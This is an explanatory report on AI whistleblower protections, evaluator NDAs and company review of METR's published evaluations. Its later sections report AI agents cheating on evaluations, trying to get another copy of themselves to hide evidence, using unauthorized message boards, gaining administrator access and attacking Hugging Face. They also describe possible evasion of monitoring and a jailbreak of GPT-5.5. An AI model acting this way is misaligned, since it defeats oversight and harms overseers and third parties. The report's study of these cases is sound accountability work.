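Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate referred it to committee. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) from the same month also included protection against retaliation. Congress had not passed any of these proposals when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August 2026.

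The Grassley bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to the attorney general, a regulator, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. An employee who won a retaliation case could get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Companies could not use a contract to waive these rights or force such disputes into private arbitration.

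The bill would set a lower threshold than SB 53, since nobody would have to predict 50 casualties. AIWI supports the bill but wants Congress to change it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, objected most strongly to the wording about a failure to respond appropriately. Under that wording, an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could claim that almost any response was appropriate.

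This matters a lot for overruled checkers, because the company has usually done something about their concern first. In the invented case, the company would call its filters an appropriate response, and the tester would have to persuade a court that they were not. If those words were deleted, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, she would have to prove only the danger.

The group also criticized the bill for ignoring violations of state law. An employee who reported that a company had broken its own framework, in violation of SB 53, would have no federal protection on that ground. It is also unclear whether the double pay would include unvested equity, which can be a large part of what an AI researcher loses when fired. The group proposed naming equity explicitly, protecting employees' immigration status, and presuming retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report.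 It also proposed fining companies up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation. A company with $500 million in revenue could be fined up to $5 million per violation, 500 times California's $10,000 penalty.

The bill would also leave out most employees of independent evaluation organizations, who have no contract of their own with the AI company. Gitau and colleagues would extend it to anyone who has access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement. They point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that protects people who report corporate fraud. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under that law, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress later added subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also protected employees of contractors.

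### Should the law protect disclosures to private safety groups?

According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock of LawAI said after OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals that California law protects reports to the government and within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to private safety groups.

Bullock's statement did not give reasons, but there are good ones. A public official who receives a trade secret has legal duties to protect it. SB 53, for instance, requires California's emergency services office to restrict companies' internal risk summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. A private group has only the duties it has agreed to. If employees could choose any group that called itself a safety organization, one might choose a careless group or one with ties to a competitor, and the company might never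 find out what the employee had disclosed.

The opposing case begins with the official recipients' limited expertise. LawAI itself says that California's attorney general and emergency services office need access to specialized expertise to evaluate reports of catastrophic AI risk. A tester who is unsure whether a result is dangerous may get a better answer from an independent virologist than from either office. LawAI also lists as a limitation of SB 53 that it does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. This is consistent with Bullock's position, because someone can support a last-resort right to go public and still oppose a general right to share secrets with private groups.

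Gitau and colleagues want federal law to protect public disclosure when reporting elsewhere has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Their argument seems even stronger for disclosure to a private expert, since a confidential conversation with one scientist reveals far less than a newspaper article. But it also depends on the employee being able to judge whether the official route has failed, and people who have just lost an argument don't always judge that well.

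The disagreement is largely about whether a government office can understand a technical warning and act on it. If it can, employees lose little by having to report there; otherwise, the law protects them only when they report to an office that cannot help.

UK law allows a private body to be an official recipient for reports in its field. Its list of prescribed persons includes the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, a charity. A US state could similarly approve a few AI evaluation groups, on condition that they protect trade secrets and have no financial ties to competitors. Employees could then report to experts, and companies would know in advance who those experts were. This compromise seems better than protecting all disclosures to private bodies or none.

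### The invented case under each law

The tester in the invented case found that a model could help a beginner with dangerous laboratory work, and her company released it despite her warning about its filters. The table shows whom each law would protect if it covered the subject of the report:

| Law | Serving employee | Former employee | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Yes | Against a new employer | Against their own employer |
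| SB 53, for lawful dangers | If the job involves safety incidents | Unclear | No |
| Federal trade secret immunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed federal act | Yes | Yes | Only if an independent contractor |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| UK law | Yes | Yes | Usually only against their own employer |

SB 53 should cover a current employee in California who tests models for dangerous abilities, because that job clearly involves assessing safety incidents. Her finding also fits the category of expert-level help with a biological weapon, as long as she can reasonably argue that a single release could harm more than 50 people. That is easier to argue for a contagious disease than for a toxin that has to reach each victim separately. The company would reply that its filters make the danger too remote. She has to prove only that she had reasonable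 cause, not that the company is wrong, and her best evidence is her record of the filters failing.

She may report to the attorney general or a federal authority. She should first compare the release with the company's published framework. If the framework promised safeguards of a certain strength and the filters fell short, she can report a violation as well as a danger. The trade secret immunity would then apply, and the attorney general could seek a fine. If the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, she may have only the danger to report.

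She still may not consult the virologist. If she does so and also makes a protected report, the company can say that it dismissed her for the unauthorized conversation and not for the report. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, but a written record of the conversation could be enough.

In London, she could report the danger without estimating casualties. If her employer did nothing, she could also make a reasonable case for consulting the virologist, especially if she disclosed only what the virologist needed to know.

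**A former employee.** If she resigns in protest and reports the finding a month later, it is unclear whether SB 53 covers her, because it refers to "an employee." She has some protection against her exit agreement if she signed it while still employed, because SB 53 bars the company from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. The trade secret immunity and the SEC rule apply to her as an individual, subject to their usual limits. If she reported a violation of law before leaving, her next employer is prohibited from punishing her for it.

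A former employee's company can no longer dismiss her, but it may be able to exclude her from a share sale. California's general law was written mainly with jobs and wages in mind, and she might struggle to show that losing a chance to sell shares counts as retaliation. The proposed federal act would at least explicitly cover former employees. She would also have to report from memory, since the immunity would not excuse her for taking files without permission.

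Now suppose the tester works for an independent organization. SB 53 does not protect her or cancel any NDA she has signed. Like any member of the public, she may report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office, but most types of incident that qualify involve actual harm, and nobody has yet used the model to hurt anyone.

If an outside evaluator's employee suspects that the AI company broke the law, the trade secret immunity lets her tell an official or a lawyer in confidence, though the company might still sue her for breaching the NDA. California's general whistleblower law would bar her own employer from punishing her for the report. That law also covers some companies that use workers supplied by a labor contractor, but an evaluator doing its own research would probably not count as a labor contractor.

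The AI company's most effective response would be to stop giving her organization access to new models. No US law described here clearly prohibits that. The EU directive treats blacklisting and the early cancellation of a service contract as retaliation, so an evaluator working in Europe would have a better claim. But the company could leave the organization out of testing for its next model and say that it had chosen someone else, and the organization might have no contract entitling it to an invitation.

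## What outside evaluators sign to test an unreleased model

The NDAs that outside evaluators sign before testing an unreleased model are rarely public. The best evidence of their terms is OpenAI's November 2025 post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, which has an appendix of excerpts.

OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative," and they appear to come from more than one agreement. Two set terms for a "Supplier" who performs services for OpenAI. The third covers a "Researcher" and uses different names for the parties and the protected information. The supplier and researcher terms are easier to understand separately because they lead to different results. OpenAI left out the rest of each contract, including any penalty for a breach, so an unpublished clause could change how these passages work.

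### What counts as confidential

The supplier terms cover anything evaluators learn about OpenAI's business, finances, products, customers, technology or research through their work, as well as the evaluators' own "Work Product." The excerpts do not define this phrase, but it presumably includes test results, notes and reports. An evaluator's conclusion that a model is dangerous would therefore become OpenAI's confidential information as soon as the evaluator wrote it down. In some agreements OpenAI apparently owns the work too, because the supplier terms provide for OpenAI to license it back to the evaluator.

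Anything an unreleased model produces is also confidential. This term is so broad that it covers a warning that the model gave dangerous instructions, as well as the instructions themselves.

The agreement's terms are also confidential. Evaluators can presumably discuss the passages that OpenAI has published, since the contract exempts information that becomes public through no fault of theirs. But an evaluator who had signed a stricter agreement could not tell anyone how it differed.

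Evaluators may use confidential information only in their work for OpenAI. Read literally, this bars an evaluator who discovers how a model hides an ability from using that discovery to design a better test for another company's model. OpenAI probably has little interest in enforcing the rule that strictly.

Terms this broad can make people hesitate to share even trivial details. Anthropic once said that working with METR had required a lot of engineering support, but didn't explain why. In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 LessWrong post, someone involved in the work explained that Anthropic had been rebuilding its systems at the time, which made it hard to keep the model running. The commenter prefaced this with "I think without breaking NDA."

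### Approval before publication

Under the supplier terms, evaluators may use their work for noncommercial research and academic publication. The work is confidential, however, and they must submit it to OpenAI and get written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure." The word "disclosure" seems to cover even showing a draft to an independent virologist.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. The published terms do not limit it to those grounds or set a deadline for an answer. If OpenAI refused permission because a finding was embarrassing, or never replied, the evaluator could not easily show that OpenAI had broken the contract. OpenAI has approved several reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and one on the o1 model by the evaluator Apollo Research.

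In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI recommended that evaluation reports tell readers which system the evaluators tested, with what safeguards, how much computing effort they spent and how they checked for misleading results, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns." Under the supplier terms, OpenAI decides which of these details an evaluator may publish about an unreleased model, so it also decides whether the report can follow these recommendations.

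### One finding, by date

Suppose an evaluator gets access to an unreleased OpenAI model on 16 February 2026. On 2 March it reports to the company that the model can guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work. OpenAI releases the model on 9 March. If the evaluator tested exactly the version that OpenAI released, the excerpts allow the following:

| Date | Supplier terms | Researcher terms |
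|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026, before release | Publication only with OpenAI's written approval | Publication only with OpenAI's written approval |
| 9 March 2026, after release | Approval still required | Noncommercial publication of results from the released version without approval |
| March 2028, two years on | No time limit in the excerpts | Free to disclose, except trade secrets |

Before release, the evaluator can warn only OpenAI. If it disagrees with the decision to release the model, it cannot say so publicly because its report is confidential.

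Under the supplier terms, a model stops counting as "non-public" once it is released, but the evaluator's work is still confidential and still needs approval. The researcher terms, by contrast, let evaluators publish results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available.

It is less clear whether this includes a test the evaluator ran before the release. The wording could allow it, since the evaluator tested the same version that the public later received. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish without approval only if they test the deployed model independently, and that pre-release results stay under NDA. A cautious evaluator would repeat the test after 9 March, but the public product might then refuse questions that the evaluator's version had answered, weakening the result.

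The two-year limit runs from the day the evaluator received the information, not from the model's release. From 16 February 2028, the evaluator could disclose anything it learned on 16 February 2026, except trade secrets. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the finding itself was still a trade secret by then, because a competitor would gain little from knowing that an old model could coach a beginner. A description of the training method behind that ability might still be a trade secret.

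In the two years after METR published its evaluation of GPT-4o in August 2024, it published evaluations of eight newer OpenAI models, according to the list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A finding held back for two years could help researchers understand how the risks had developed, but it would come too late to affect how people used the model.

OpenAI's definition of a non-public model includes "versions and snapshots," so if an evaluator tested a snapshot (a version saved partway through development), releasing a later version does not make the snapshot's results public. Under the researcher terms, the evaluator would have to wait two years or get approval to publish the results. Under the supplier terms, it might never be able to publish them without approval.

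Evaluators often test versions that the company never intends to release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave them early snapshots as well as the final candidates, and gave some evaluators "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests. These models give the clearest evidence of what a system can do because refusals do not hide its abilities, so the most alarming results may stay confidential the longest.

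Companies have reason to be careful with results from a pre-release snapshot, because the released product can behave differently. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, METR's predecessor tested early versions but could not fine-tune them for particular tasks. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes OpenAI's warning that the final version had improved in ways that could make it more capable of seeking power. Results from the snapshots might therefore have made the product look safer than it was. Labeling results with the version tested would reduce this problem without requiring evaluators to keep them confidential.

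### Can an evaluator tell a regulator?

The researcher terms allow disclosures "required by law or court order." If a state attorney general subpoenaed an evaluator's results, the evaluator could hand them over, but it would have to try to limit what it disclosed, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. OpenAI would therefore normally learn of the request.

This exception does not cover voluntary reports, because no law requires the evaluator to make them. Neither set of terms, as published, permits such reports. The supplier excerpts do not mention legal orders, but a private contract would not normally excuse anyone from obeying a subpoena.

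The SEC rule and the federal trade secret immunity discussed earlier can help an evaluator who suspects a violation of law. They would not protect an evaluator who thought a model was dangerous but its release lawful. A court might refuse to punish a confidential report about a threat to public safety, but the evaluator could not count on that.

A regulator could solve the problem by demanding the information, which would make the disclosure required instead of voluntary. But the regulator would have to know what to ask for, and the evaluator could not hint at it without disclosing something confidential.

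OpenAI lets its own staff go to government agencies without telling the company. It may give evaluators the same freedom in an unpublished clause. If not, it could add a sentence allowing them to tell regulators confidentially about serious risks to the public. This would not expose its secrets to competitors, and evaluators would not have to rely on a judge's sympathy.

### What other companies allow

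Other companies have described their terms mainly in safety reports and survey answers. The table combines the Future of Life Institute's 2026 comparison with its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which has the most recent information on publication terms at xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Company | What evaluators may publish about pre-release tests | What the company publishes itself |
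|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Results it has approved | Agreed excerpts or its own summary, with the final say |
| Anthropic | Results after its review and possible redaction | Its own summary |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Its own high-level summary, with the final say |
| Meta | Not stated | A summary of some findings |
| xAI (2025) | Results after its review and possible redaction | Not stated |
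| Z.ai (2025) | Results without approval, after release | Not stated |

These descriptions give much less information than a contract would. "After company review" could mean that the company has a week to point out a leaked password, or that it can delete any paragraph it dislikes. An evaluator may also have negotiated better terms than the company's standard answer suggests.

Z.ai stated the most generous terms. In an earlier survey, the company, then called Zhipu AI, told the Future of Life Institute that it had committed to reproducing independent reports without redactions. But in 2026 it reported that it had commissioned no outside testing of its GLM-5 model before release, so there were no findings to publish under those terms.

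Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers in 2025, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. A journalist can now ask these evaluators whether the company's summary is fair, though they may not be free to answer.

California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois require large developers releasing a new model to summarize how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer writes this summary, so readers can learn that a test took place without learning what the evaluator thought of the release.

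### FrontierMath and the secret sponsor

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions confidential, because the questions lose much of their value if a company can train a model on them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it not to store or analyze an evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission. OpenAI offers evaluators a similar arrangement on request, when technically possible.

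In 2024 OpenAI paid the research organization Epoch AI to write 300 difficult problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark that measures how well AI models do advanced mathematics. OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Their agreement let Epoch test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved.

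Epoch AI asked for this permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, according to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Permission came only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI promoted o3 with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems.

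A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement in January 2025. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark, and many had not known who was funding it. Some might have refused to help build a test that OpenAI could use to improve its models.

Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu apologized in the comments, writing that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who funded the work and who could see the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later said that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, as long as it did not name OpenAI, but that it had told only some of them.

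Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Even a written agreement would not have reassured one contributor, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept its promise. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was genuine, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. Epoch was still preparing 50 of these problems.

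The FrontierMath contract kept readers from learning what they needed to judge how independent the benchmark was, though no evidence emerged that OpenAI cheated. FrontierMath did not test for dangerous abilities, but a similar clause in a safety evaluation could let a company cite an "independent" result while the evaluator couldn't say who had paid for it. Epoch AI promised to disclose such arrangements in future, and its *Our funding* page now lists grants and other funding with dates and amounts.

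### Rules that evaluators set for themselves

Some evaluators restrict their staff more than a contract might require. METR's six levels of secrecy cover its relationships with companies, its funding and its policy work as well as unreleased models.

METR uses animal codenames for unreleased models, such as "playful-panda." Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it refers to, and they call the model's developer the "playful-panda lab." New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

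METR also tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Staff may say that a company's published safety framework lacks something METR recommends, or that one model did better than another in METR's published tests. Outside official communications, they should avoid saying that no company has a model that can do a certain task, because this could reveal what METR had or had not seen in unreleased models.

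METR staff should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model. If they denied having access whenever that was true, people could infer from a refusal to answer that METR did have it. The rule is meant to prevent that inference. Former OpenAI staff did the opposite when they announced that they were free to criticize the company, which made other people's silence more informative.

These rules protect the companies and METR's own access, and they reduce the damage one careless person could do. They also prevent METR from correcting some public mistakes. If a senator claimed that no AI could do something METR had just seen an unreleased model do, a METR researcher could not contradict the claim. So outsiders should not take the absence of a warning from METR as a sign that an unreleased model is safe.

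*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, "all under NDA," with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), METR's Beth Barnes told the podcaster Daniel Filan that the organization could only ask for permission to publish afterwards. She compared METR to the people who measure air quality in a chicken barn, as opposed to those who write angry letters about it. That role is reasonable as long as the public does not expect METR to raise the alarm.

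### Access in exchange for silence

The main argument for these NDAs is that without them evaluators would not get access to a model until it was public. OpenAI says it uses them so it can share information it would otherwise withhold. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, received prototypes of GPT-5.5's safeguards and unpublished details of how OpenAI monitors biological requests. Even *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, which urged companies to give evaluators more access, acknowledged that early access could lead to leaks of release dates, new abilities or embarrassing demonstrations of models misbehaving.

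The growth of outside testing fits this argument. The 2024 post found only one recent public case of a company giving an outside evaluator access before release, and that access was minimal. When OpenAI released GPT-5 a year later, it named nine outside groups that had tested it. Evaluators who have no agreement with a company have to wait until its model is released. METR, for example, tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen after release, without the developers' involvement.

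This is a strong argument for having an NDA, but it does not justify one as broad as OpenAI's. A contract could protect the model's design, the release date and the dangerous details of a test while still letting the evaluator publish its main conclusion on release day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests other protections, such as banning copies outside the company or having a third party hold sensitive notes. It warns that overly restrictive terms could stop evaluators from following up on unexpected findings.

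Critics argue that the contract matters less than an evaluator's need to be invited back. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies take part in evaluations voluntarily, so evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize their future access. An evaluator may soften a report before the company sees it, and even a clause that fully protected the right to publish would not prevent this, because the company would not have censored anything.

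OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the results of an evaluation, but even METR, which takes no payment, faces this pressure because it needs companies to give it access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) compares paid evaluators to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate securities, and a bank that did not get the rating it wanted could go to another agency.

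The comparison has limits. A bank needed a top rating to sell its securities, whereas an AI company can release a model without any outside approval. Companies also have some reason to invite demanding evaluators, because praise from an evaluator known to be lenient is not very convincing. Unflattering results do not always stay hidden either. OpenAI's May 2026 recommendations discuss an attack, found by the UK's AI Security Institute, that got GPT-5.5 to answer every type of malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. But the institute is part of a government, which a company would find harder to exclude than a small nonprofit.

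It is difficult to measure how much evaluators hold back, because a finding they decide not to pursue leaves no public record. They have an incentive to hold back because they need access to the models. An evaluator who fears losing access is unlikely to test the limits of an unclear contract clause, so the company rarely has to enforce the clause. Some terms changed in autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let certain evaluators work inside the companies, but both still choose whom to admit.

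Laws that require independent assessment would weaken the exchange of confidentiality for access. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor's pay cannot depend on the outcome, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the full report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit checks whether the company has met its obligations under its safety framework, so it will not necessarily show whether a new model is dangerous. The company also chooses the auditor and can switch to a different one the next year.

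Kalkar and colleagues propose an independent fund that would collect the money for evaluations, assign the evaluators and pay them. The company and an oversight body would both receive the full report, regulators would see it when the company needed to fix something, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. Evaluators would still keep trade secrets confidential, but a company could not keep a serious finding from the authorities by refusing to approve publication. California took a smaller step in September 2026 with SB 813, which lets the state certify independent evaluators but does not require any company to use one.

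## How company review has changed evaluators' published reports

OpenAI's right to approve an evaluator's report matters to the public only if the company uses it to change what people read. METR provides the best record of such changes because it usually publishes a note explaining what a company could review and what was removed as a result. METR has consistently said that companies' edits did not change its conclusions. Readers cannot see the removed passages to check this, but the notes are detailed enough to compare redactions with other limits, such as how much time METR had and which questions it could ask.

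### GPT-5 and the answers readers could not see

METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025, and it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. On LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the published version left out:

- details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some background on an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August

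Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for a company to review a public report that METR did not present as formal oversight.

The missing checklist details probably matter most. An outside evaluator cannot see how a company trained a model, so METR asked OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Part of the evidence was therefore OpenAI's statements about itself, and readers could not see exactly what OpenAI had said.

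In November 2025, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers about a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. METR considered the summary accurate, but it assumed OpenAI's answers were true and had not verified them.

One entry in the summary reveals very little. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was about 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR projected that OpenAI's models would reach at most about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that models below 20 hours, which it chose as a cautious upper limit, were unlikely to cause the catastrophes it was studying. Readers learn only that OpenAI had shared confidential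 information about whether the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit were reasonable. Although they can follow METR's calculation, they cannot judge how strongly that information supports those assumptions.

### gpt-oss and the advice OpenAI did not take

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also released in August 2025, is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and retrain it. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the model on biology and hacking tasks to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR reviewed the method under an NDA and again needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

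OpenAI limited the review to suggestions for additional tests or for drawing out the model's best performance. The suggestions had to concern catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. An earlier version of its guidelines had also invited suggestions about safeguards. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model, or what might happen if someone with more resources than OpenAI's scenario assumed, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model extensively and published the result.

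METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine and gave METR its reasons for rejecting the others. METR's own count was slightly lower:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Requests for other information | 3 | 1 |

These add up to eight. METR did not explain the difference, but OpenAI may have counted as adopted one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI followed METR's other five urgent recommendations and rejected four of the six proposals for additional tests, none of which METR had marked urgent.

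The partly addressed recommendation concerned how OpenAI decides whether a model reaches its High threshold in biology. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. A model's score on that test therefore seemed likely to decide whether it counted as High, and METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria.

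OpenAI replied that it decided through "a holistic process" in which it considered test results, likely threats and safeguards. METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper on the retraining experiments. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds," or limits set in advance, but it did not disclose the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

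METR published this exchange and said it hoped OpenAI would open the thresholds to outside scrutiny. This means OpenAI approved a post that criticized a central part of its safety framework, which is good evidence that the company does not simply use its approval right to delete criticism.

However, METR's discussion of OpenAI's response to the request for criteria originally described differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it treats the contents of pre-release drafts as confidential. METR did so and called the change a material edit, but said that its conclusions had not changed.

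Readers therefore know that METR found OpenAI's answer inadequate, but not whether OpenAI's draft was more specific than the paper. Any difference could be embarrassing for the company or a trivial matter of wording. If evaluators can discuss only the final version of a document, they cannot show the public how a company's reasoning changed during the review.

METR was overruled on this point, but the disagreement was much milder than one over whether to release a model. The review could not have led to a public disagreement about the release, because OpenAI had not asked for METR's opinion on it.

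### Reviews of Anthropic's own reports

Under a different arrangement, Anthropic has written its own risk report, redacted it for publication and asked METR for a separate review. METR's reviewers see the unredacted text, so they can tell readers whether the redacted passages matter. By November 2025, METR had reviewed one such report, on the risk that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work at the company.

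This has an advantage over OpenAI's system because someone other than the company judges the redactions. The reviewer's objections also appear in the reviewer's own document, so Anthropic's cuts to its report do not remove them.

A reviewer can read every word of a company's report and still miss a fact the company left out. METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. It also wanted outside organizations to make their own assessments, using their own assumptions about what could go wrong.

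### The Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of "rogue deployments," in which AI agents inside a company run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and described how its staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

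METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

This gave METR more editorial freedom than it had with GPT-5 or gpt-oss, but METR made concessions in return. The most unusual was that, until a company had approved the use of any of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot for any reason without the public learning that it had taken part. Since METR wrote the private reports before asking for approval, a company could in principle have read an unfavorable assessment of itself and then left.

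This could make the whole industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join a similar study and four of them have serious problems. If two of those four leave silently and everyone else stays, the public report covers eight companies, two of which have serious problems:

4/10 = 40% before the exits, and 2/8 = 25% after them

The problem would look much less common even if METR had described every remaining company accurately and nobody had redacted a word.

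It is not publicly known whether any company left the pilot. The exit clause may have done little harm this time, because the companies that stayed include the developers of the strongest public models. It may also have persuaded some of those companies to join. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced its decision to offer the clause.

The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. In a *redaction summary statement* at the top of the report, METR said that it considered none of the missing material important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR explained that it mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and that this judgment was subjective. Companies had removed some interesting supporting details that did not meet this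 standard.

METR also admitted to holding back voluntarily. It objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, though most careful authors would cut such a claim anyway.

METR's decision to avoid inviting comparisons between companies probably deprived readers of more information. METR had private evidence from four competitors about how they monitored their agents. A regulator or prospective employee, for example, will have trouble learning from the report which company monitors its agents worst. METR stood by its conclusions and said that future assessments should have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see.

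### GPT-5.6 Sol under the older terms

In June 2026, a month after the Frontier Risk Report, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it again needed the company's approval. METR (2026) described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not judge conclusions about safety. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone, and METR could publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public.

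METR also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and advised the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. The understanding seems to have worked, but it did not bind OpenAI.

The published report was unflattering. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating made the model's time horizon almost impossible to measure. METR got about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and considered neither figure reliable. It also reported incidents, shared by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

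METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, and thought this suggested the company would also notice more dangerous behavior. But METR warned that models might be learning to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and that a pre-release evaluation could not rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

Events over the next few weeks made the reassurance look weaker. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board in late May. OpenAI later concluded that one of its models first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June, the day METR published its report. In July, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realize this for about a week.

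There is no public account of whether OpenAI had told METR about the message board before the June report. If it had not, METR could have described the publication review accurately and readers would still have been missing the most important fact, because an evaluator can report a redaction only if it has seen the information.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited in three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and they agreed on terms on 29 July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out those terms in unusual detail. It was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

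OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which it said ran from the first administrator access to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates are sensible for an inquiry into one attack, but they excluded the message boards that agents had been using during training since May, as well as a later attack on OpenAI itself. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quoted OpenAI's acknowledgment that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. OpenAI wrote little about this, and no outsider investigated it.

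The parties also agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed the day before in a public post about how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators to find out what "motives" drove an agent's misbehavior and how they arose from training and deployment. The agreement let the investigators study the agents' reasoning but not where it came from. It also excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

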